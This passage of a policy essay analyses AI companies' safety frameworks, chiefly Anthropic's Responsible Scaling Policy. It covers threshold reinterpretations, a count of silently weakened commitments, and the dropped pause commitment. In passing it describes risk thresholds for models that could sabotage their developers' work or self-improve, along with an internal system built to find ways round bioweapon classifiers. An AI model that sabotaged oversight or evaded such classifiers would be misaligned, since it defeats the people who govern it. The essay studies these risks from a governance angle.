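In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky argued that RSPs would do the reverse of what the critics feared. People who reject an immediate halt to AI development might still accept a conditional one, he wrote. Someone sure that no model will ever help a novice build a biological weapon gives up nothing by agreeing that companies should stop if one does. RSPs could therefore win support from people who disagree about how large the risks are, and Karnofsky expected this broader consensus to make well-designed regulation easier to pass.

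The argument is good but incomplete, because people who agree on a condition can still disagree about whether a model has met it. This happened with Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological weapons. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross early enough to avoid doing serious harm but late enough to persuade governments to act.

He had hoped that RSPs would help build consensus on regulation strict enough to keep risks low. By his own account, that consensus did not form, and he is "sad and disappointed" at how little interest there is. He also appears to be the person who replied that this reflects even worse on the campaign for an immediate pause, because politicians who would not support a halt that might never happen were very unlikely to support one that started at once.

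Habryka answered that a sudden pause in 2023 had never been the realistic alternative. He had in mind measures that would slow development gradually, such as liability for harm, limits on building data centres and taxes on AI chips. He also thought that political support for slowing AI was about as high as he had expected, or a little higher. So the two sides disagree about what would have happened if the field had put its effort into the stricter demand, which can't be tested. The failure of the consensus counts against the original promise of RSPs, but it does not show that they made things worse.

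### How Anthropic's leaders speak about the risk

Karnofsky treats the lack of political will as a fact that Anthropic has to work around. I.M.J. McInnis, commenting on his post, objected that the heads of AI companies help create or prevent that will by what they say in public. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that a company that changes its plans because nobody wants regulation should have been calling for it loudly, and said he had not seen Anthropic's leaders do this.

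Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the same theme in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He says he is not sure whether it is moral to build superintelligence because you think you can do it more safely than your rivals. But he thinks anyone who takes on the job has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

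His main example is a September interview in which the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei turned instead to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately. The closest Amodei came to an answer was that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

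In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the dangers of powerful AI, Amodei (2026) gave a reason for speaking carefully. He urged people to avoid "doomerism", meaning treating the risks in a quasi-religious way. He thought that sensational voices had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024 and made a backlash inevitable. Someone who believes this will sound calm on television even if he is worried.

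Anthropic also acknowledged the danger in its share prospectus, which warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. But Soares's complaint is about what people hear in television interviews, which reach a far larger audience than a prospectus does. A company spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic wanted to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". Critics had found that same assumption in the phrase "responsible scaling" three years earlier, though the spokesperson presented it as something the company still had to prove.

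### Did it change anyone's mind?

The evidence on the naming argument is mostly recollections by people who had already taken a side. Researchers could get much stronger evidence by testing the argument directly. They would show two groups of officials the same policy, under Anthropic's title for one group and Campos's for the other, and ask each group how worried it was.

The best evidence concerns recruitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting their commitments as firmer than they were, and of using them to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He suspected, but could not confirm, that the commitments had also helped attract investors. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas agreed that the RSP "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thought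 that talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI had mattered more. He added that many employees, himself included, had shown poor judgement in how they described the commitments. Thomas's account is more credible than a critic's because, as an employee, he had reason to play this down.

Habryka recalls people telling him that America had to beat China to powerful AI. When he answered that China would steal the model, they would reply that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. Habryka had always thought Anthropic couldn't keep that commitment without drastic measures. If he remembers these conversations correctly, some people based their strategy on safeguards that did not exist. But another commenter, who had spent a lot of time discussing this level of security with funders and policy researchers, had never heard any of them mention Anthropic's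 RSP. Karnofsky was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had made important decisions because of the policy.

Even if all these recollections are accurate, they are mostly about people who trusted what the policy promised, such as a job applicant who believed that Anthropic would pause or a strategist who believed that it would keep its models from Chinese spies. The same promises would probably have reassured them just as much under the title "Voluntary Safety Commitments". Campos's disclaimer might have done more good than his new name for the policy, because these readers would have learned from it not to rely on the policy.

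It is harder to argue that the word "responsible" won over investors. Those who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 had a prospectus that mentioned existential risk, and they still valued the company at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day. They may have trusted Anthropic to manage the risk, or may not have taken the warning seriously. Either way, Anthropic could raise money after disclosing the risk, so it did not need a reassuring policy title to do so.

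The policy also did not keep safety advocates quiet. In the 2023 conversation, the more critical speaker worried that people had to object soon, because within a few years too many careers would depend on good relations with the AI companies. Yet on the day of the share listing, more than a hundred protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". The speaker may still have been right about people who work at the companies, since these critics had already left or never joined.

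Anthropic may even have drawn more criticism than its rivals because it presented itself as the responsible company. One reader of Mowshowitz's post no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value, but was also distressed that people punished it more for breaking safety promises than they punished OpenAI for "laughing at the idea of safety".

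## How far can companies reinterpret or rewrite their own thresholds?

It is often hard to tell whether a company has broken a safety promise, because the company also decides what the promise means. If a model seems close to a capability threshold, the company can interpret the threshold narrowly enough to exclude the model, decide that the evidence does not show the model has crossed it, or change the text. Anthropic has done all three with its threshold for AI that automates AI research, though in November 2026 it also declared that threshold met.

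### Anthropic's AI-research threshold

If a developer's models can do AI research, they could help build better models, which would speed up the research further. Anthropic added a threshold for this in October 2024 because progress might be faster than it could evaluate the risks. It split the threshold in two in March 2025 and has reworded it several times since.

| Version | What would cross the threshold | What Anthropic said it would then do |
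|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025), lower threshold | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | Have ASL-3 security in place, and write a case that it has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels |
| 2.2, upper threshold | Two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, within one year | Have at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states, and probably write a similar case |
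| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess its models' alignment and publish the findings |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI | The same as in version 3.0 |

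The largest change came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has a single threshold. Williams and Freund point out that this was the upper of the two earlier thresholds, and that Anthropic no longer promises the written case that went with the lower one. A model could now do everything an entry-level researcher does without crossing the threshold. The policy also turned protection against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

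Version 3.4 defines a doubled rate of progress with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years would then give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that achieves an 81-fold gain in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

Anthropic warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. On the same figures, if AI doubled the pace of algorithmic gains but compute still grew threefold, the yearly gain would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or only a year and a half of normal progress. For an 81-fold gain, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which normally takes three.

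Anthropic used the same reasoning in version 2.2, with a different baseline. It estimated that progress from 2018 to 2024 had averaged about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year meant 35², which it rounded to 1,000-fold. The 9-fold baseline in version 3.4 is only an illustration, so the drop from 1,000 to 81 does not mean that the threshold became easier to cross.

The new baseline may make the threshold harder to cross. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. For example, suppose progress ran at a pace of 1 until 2024, and extra computing power then raised it to 1.5 for three generations. The old threshold would be 2 and the new one 3. But version 3.4 requires only that AI's role in the doubling be "plausible", which is easier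 to show than that AI caused it.

### Reading the words narrowly

Under version 2.2, if the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. It would then try to clear up the ambiguity in the next version.

One such question, which came up before the July 2026 revision, was whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its old pace. AI would then have doubled the pace of progress compared with what it would have been, but the trend would show no acceleration. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that "we would not" consider the threshold crossed, and it revised the threshold to match.

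Anthropic's reason is sensible, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may stay steady. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and its staff might understand much less of what their models were doing. Under the narrow reading, other parts of the policy have to address that danger.

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic was therefore still settling what the threshold meant when its models may already have reached it. There is no public evidence that Anthropic narrowed the wording to avoid a crossing, and it published its reasoning and a marked-up copy of the changes.

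### Deciding that the evidence falls short

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR, which had seen some non-public material, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

By August Anthropic was less confident. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, the company said that its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer registered improvements. It still judged that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, and that its models did not meet the threshold.

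METR reviewed this judgement with access to the private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figures behind the disagreement: Anthropic had publicly described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2", and METR calculated from the private report that it was 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

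When the result is 1.97 and the threshold is 2, the decision is a matter of judgement, since nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's own estimate for the autumn was that progress had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought the same evidence showed that the threshold had already been crossed. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

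Anthropic then changed its position within days. On 2 November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it said in the technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. These statements are compatible because the policy allows for a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

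The determination is evidence that Anthropic does not always settle doubtful cases in its own favour. It could have waited for a model that clearly qualified. It also had not rewritten the threshold to escape the result as of 2 December, when it still listed version 3.4 as current. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. He also predicted that companies would act on an obvious danger even if no model had technically crossed the threshold.

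But the admission required less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Under version 2.2, a doubling would have required security good enough to keep out state attackers. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic itself had argued that such expensive consequences gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed. The November decision fits that argument, since it came after Anthropic had reduced the consequences. It also fits a critic's view that companies will admit to crossing a threshold once the admission requires little of them.

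Anthropic still has some room for interpretation. Version 3.4 requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. A determination about future models does not clearly make any current model "highly capable". Anthropic sometimes invites outside review anyway, as it did with METR. But outsiders who read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other developers move faster.

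### Changing the text

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research shows how a small edit can widen a company's discretion. In September 2025, the company removed the example of a doubled pace and changed "can or has been used" to "has been used". A model that could greatly speed up AI research would no longer meet the threshold if nobody had yet used it to do so. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and dropping "can" does make the threshold clearer, but it is vaguer without the number.

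A company can also keep a threshold but change what it does when a model crosses it. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. Anthropic already had a similar clause. OpenAI listed the new clause in its changelog, but the clause is still open to objection because how well OpenAI protects a dangerous model may now depend on its least careful rival.

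Of the changes companies have made to their policies, one of Anthropic's comes closest to weakening a safeguard just as a model was about to trigger it. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of its policy stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to protect against "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. Later that month, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. It argued that someone trying to make a bioweapon was more likely to get round the model's safeguards than to steal the weights, and that few employees were capable of the theft. These arguments are reasonable, but they would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model was about to need the standard.

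### Counting the changes

Individual examples can mislead, since a critic will pick the worst ones. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to count all the changes. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that could still be found, along with whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven companies had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, from firm promises to statements that a company "may" do something.

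Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording alone did not count. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Zhu called the change partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but did not say how it had changed, and silent if the account mentioned neither.

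| Revision | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened or removed them | New commitments | Changes not clearly identified | Changes wholly silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 82% | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 94% | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 74% | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 38% | 11 | 48% | 11% |
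| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 46% | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 69% | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 73% | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 65% | 22 | No account | No account |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. In the eight revisions that companies explained, they failed to clearly identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%), including 118 (30%) that they did not announce at all. The 64% and 30% figures exclude xAI, which explained none of its four revisions, so they somewhat understate how often companies in the industry fail to disclose changes.

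The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 48%. That method is generous to the companies, since a new statement that a company "may" do something does not make up for a lost promise. Much of the difference comes from Meta's 57 additions. Even with additions counted this way, weakenings make up 65% of all material changes in Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0.

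Zhu also found that companies were less clear about weakenings than strengthenings. They failed to identify 70% of weakenings clearly, against 52% of strengthenings. The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, where companies said nothing about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Most of the gap comes from changes that companies mentioned without saying which way the commitment had moved, which they did for 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

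This may be innocent. Staff who write a changelog theme by theme may overlook individual commitments that changed under each heading. Zhu thinks this fits the large number of partly announced changes, but it does not explain why weakenings are announced less clearly. That may be because organisations like to display what they have added and say less about what they have loosened, or simply because the people who write the changelogs are enthusiastic about the new measures. Zhu makes no claim about intent, and omissions from a changelog cannot show it.

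A large weakness of the method is that language models did most of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass over all 710 rows. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot-check of 45 led to one change. Further Claude runs tested the results, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models agreed well on whether a change was material and which way it went, but less well on whether a company had announced it. On that question, two other Claude models tested on a sample of fifty rows fell below the level of agreement usually required for even tentative conclusions.

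This matters most for the lenient measure, under which 53% of changes counted as silent before Zhu re-examined the disputed rows and 30% did afterwards. The stricter figure fell only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings only from 77% to 75%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments loosened them is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for silence. Without a comparison with other industries, nobody can say whether a 64% rate of silent changes is unusually high.

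### Anthropic's rewrite, change by change

Anthropic's largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 2.2 to 3.0, made 86 material changes. The company clearly announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce the other 27. Readers of its account therefore could not clearly identify 58 of the changes (67%). A more lenient measure, which counts only the unannounced changes, gives 31%.

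Anthropic announced that it had removed the pause commitment and explained its reasons at length, but it announced only part of a change to the timing of tests. Version 2.2 called for a full assessment when a model reached four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed. Anthropic said it would now publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but did not say that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

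One of the silent changes mattered in practice. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no firm threshold yet. The only entry was cyber operations, for which Anthropic had promised specialist testing and said it would consider restricting access. Anthropic dropped the list in version 3.0. Two months later, it released Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability triggered nothing under the policy. Keeping the old text might not have changed the release, since it had no firm cyber threshold either, but it would have given outsiders a specific promise to ask about.

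A "silent" change can still be noticed. Williams and Freund compared the two texts and saw that the new policy had dropped the references to cyber operations without explanation. Most journalists, legislators and customers are unlikely to make that comparison.

Zhu found nine cases in which companies replaced a document without changing its version number. Most of the replacements made trivial corrections, but by late March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that made two material changes. One narrowed the scope of the whole framework so that it no longer covered models that only match the best existing ones.

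### The case for letting policies change

Defenders of the companies can reasonably reply that a policy written in 2023 should have changed by 2026. In 2023 nobody knew how to test for most of these dangers, so a company that had kept its first policy unchanged would now be running poor tests. Williams and Freund think it is good that Anthropic keeps revising its policy, because the industry should not settle on one approach too early. Karnofsky adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said so, though he accepts that people easily got the impression that it was more binding.

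Some of the revisions fit this defence well. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, so that crossing it prompts further evaluation instead of automatically requiring ASL-3. Anthropic no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first described, needed such strong safeguards. The company also admits that the AI-research threshold has been hard to define, and the disagreement over 1.97 confirms this.

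But if better science were driving most of the revisions, companies should have found some early commitments too strict and others too lax. Instead, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, while the models became far more capable. The defence could still be right if the first policies were unusually strict. Companies may have promised too much when dangerous models seemed far away, then learned how expensive the promises would be to keep. However, Campos and other outside critics thought that even the first versions were too weak, and a safeguard can be expensive and still necessary.

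The reasons companies give for changes are a better guide than the totals. A company that lengthens the interval between tests because hurried tests were poor is responding to evidence about evaluation. OpenAI's clause about rivals is a response to competition, which better science would not remove. Google DeepMind removed the doubled pace without giving a reason in its announcement, and xAI did not explain why it replaced a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest with a general description of acceptable risk. The need to revise policies is a good defence of changes based on evidence about evaluation, but a poor defence of unexplained changes that make a threshold harder to check.

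The 2026 revisions are more mixed than earlier ones. Fewer than half of the changes to existing commitments in Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 weakened them, and both companies added new commitments. However, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. Counting commitments gives a major concession like this the same weight as a new procedure.

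### A duty to list every change

Zhu would let companies keep revising their policies but require them to list every material change to a commitment, say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, and let readers check the list against the text. Existing legal duties to explain revisions do not require this. Even a long explanation can leave out most changes: by Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words.

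Such a list would have had 86 entries for version 3.0. One entry would have recorded that Anthropic weakened its commitment by removing the list of capabilities under investigation, which included cyber operations. Anthropic could still have defended the decision, but it would have had to do so openly.

Anthropic already does part of this voluntarily. It has published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu examined the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries had not clearly identified. But it marked spelling and style edits in the same way, and for two of the five changes nothing indicated whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. After a complete rewrite, a list of changes would be more useful than a redline, which would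 mark almost everything.

The duty would add little work, since the people who rewrite a policy have to compare the versions anyway. Companies would probably dispute which changes were material, so a regulator would need to decide. Companies would also have to keep old versions available. Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. But it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

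A list of edits would not help outsiders check a company's narrow reading of unchanged wording, or its decision that 1.97 falls below a threshold of 2. For that, they need to see the evidence, as METR did, and be free to publish enough of it for others to judge.

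## What does the loss of Anthropic's pause commitment show?

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever the required safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of its policy contains no such general promise, a change Anthropic explained at length. The removal of this pause commitment is a good test of what a voluntary promise is worth. The exceptions to the promise also matter, because Anthropic had already widened them sixteen months earlier.

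### From "extreme emergency" to ordinary competition

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted by Mowshowitz, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its next models if it became able to scale faster than it could put the matching safety procedures in place.

The escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that an "imminent global catastrophe" is likely unless somebody stops it. AI also had to be useful for stopping it. A rival company that was merely less careful than Anthropic would not have qualified.

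In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the clause to cover competitors. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer would pass, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the rival also had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models.

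Anthropic could use the new clause even if there was no bad actor and no imminent catastrophe. It would decide for itself whether a rival's protections were equivalent, usually without being able to inspect them. METR's 2023 proposal was stricter because it required a company to lobby for regulation before using such a clause. Anthropic promised to make its case to the government only once the clause applied.

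Even so, Anthropic kept describing its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that the escape clause was in a footnote. Version 3.0 dropped both the description and the footnote. Anthropic now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs.

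### The white knight objection

Campos warned in October 2023 that METR's version of the exception, which he called the "white knight clause", would undo the commitment, because every company thinks it is safer than the others.

Suppose companies A and B both adopt such a clause, and each believes that its own safeguards are better. A is close to a threshold with its next model, and its safeguards are late. B sees a less careful rival about to pass the threshold, so it uses its clause and carries on without finishing its safeguards. A can now point to B and do the same. Neither company has broken its policy or lied. The promise would bind only a company that considered its rivals at least as careful as itself, or one too far ahead to worry about rivals.

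Anthropic removed its whole promise to pause without ever publicly invoking its clause. It argued that less careful developers might set the pace if it paused. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Campos had therefore identified the reasoning that would end the commitment, though Anthropic acted on it before any rival had put it in that position.

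Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, defends the exception. He never wanted careful companies to slow down alone while others rushed ahead. His position is compatible with Campos's. A promise with the exception binds hardly anyone, but if the exception is removed, a company that fears its rivals has a strong reason to break the promise. A rule that covered every company would avoid the problem, but no company can impose one on its rivals.

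### What version 3.0 put in its place

Anthropic now keeps one list of what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another of what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
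| Helping expert-backed teams to make new types of weapon | Extend protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same case for well-resourced groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| Models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage their developer's work | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk | Argue strongly that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
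| Automating AI research | Pursue security research, log critical development work, assess alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong case covering state-backed users, malicious insiders (even the chief executive) and models with dangerous goals |

Anthropic could do everything in the middle column without showing that its models were safe. It mainly plans to report on the risk of sabotage. It expects to meet the industry standard for sabotage and known weapons, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan.

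In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI-research threshold.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
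- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will delay until it matches them.

Now suppose that every competitor is careful except one, which is close behind Anthropic. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because not every competitor has strong safeguards. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

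Williams and Freund describe the change as a new baseline. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. A third promise is easier to trigger. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but it does not promise to delay anything in the meantime.

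#### Goals and reports

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews to push staff to meet them. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time when he tries to beat his personal record than when he tries to beat the world record.

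There is some evidence that this works. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways round the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of doing this by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it succeeded on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with the programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. By April 2026, Anthropic had also met its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, but this is less impressive because launching a project is much easier than getting results from it. The company also chooses the goals and judges for itself whether it has met them.

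Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are more demanding. In them, Anthropic must say whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks, and acknowledge significant risks even if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it thinks the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its rivals are, it must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. In some such cases, the report must be approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of its directors.

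This keeps the admission that the 2024 escape clause required, but drops the promise to stop that the clause was an exception to. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while still justifying deployment would not provoke the same reaction.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models. Karnofsky says the requirement is limited because a reviewer would see highly sensitive material and could publicly criticise Anthropic, which could not easily answer without revealing secrets. He also says that the requirement should ideally start at a lower capability level, and that it doesn't partly because Anthropic ran out of time to work out where to set it.

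### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Readers soon asked whether Anthropic could still pause. In version 3.1, published on 2 April 2026, the company made clear that it could, even where the policy did not require it. In the current text, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in such cases to make its models safer. That is a statement of attitude, and Anthropic presented it as a clarification of what was already true.

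Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is the most useful of the later changes because executives no longer have sole control over whether a voluntary review happens. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new types of weapon. A model now crosses it if it can stand in for specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from the world's top few hundred or so.

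Version 3.4, published in July, changed who can read the full Risk Reports. All staff with regular clearance used to receive them without redactions. Now Anthropic promises unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cites the company's growth and the sensitivity of some material. Leaks are a real concern, but the original plan relied on employees to object if the public report left out too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the full one. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public report, at least in general terms.

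None of these versions, of which 3.4 is still the latest, restored the pause commitment.

### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment is a collective action problem: the risk to the world depends on all developers, so one company cannot keep it low by itself. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

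A company that pauses cannot make the whole industry safe, but it does stop adding to the risk itself, so its pause would not necessarily make things worse. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 4.9%, and it falls to about 3.9% if one of them stops. For the pause to backfire, it would have to raise the risk from each of the other four by more than a quarter, to above 1.25%.

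If the developer that stops is twice as safe as the rest, with a risk of 0.5%, the others need to become only about an eighth more dangerous. The argument is therefore stronger for a company that is much safer than its rivals and has a lot of influence over them. Campos's objection applies here too, since both are flattering things for a company to believe about itself.

Anthropic has some evidence of its influence in the frameworks that followed its own and in the classifiers against biological weapons that other companies have since added. But Dario Amodei accepts that a safety-focused company in the lead also speeds up its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls this "a real tension" and says Anthropic has navigated it imperfectly. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

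Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would use any pause to try to overtake them. He therefore does not think the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem like the prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that everyone hold back. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to delay when all its competitors have strong safeguards is unlikely ever to apply. A public promise to pause might have been useful as an opening offer if, as the official account holds, rivals would hold back given assurances.

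Williams and Freund also disagree with Karnofsky about how others would react to a pause. They think it could have spurred others to deal with the collective action problem. Karnofsky thinks that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He does not rule out a future pause, and has a document on the circumstances that might justify one, but it is private, so outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

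Whichever of them is right, the argument supports regulation. Williams and Freund write that a company that believes only collective action will work should push for stronger rules, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing less of this than its own reasoning called for.

### The incentive to deny that a model is dangerous

Anthropic's second reason concerns honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wished the pressure were not there.

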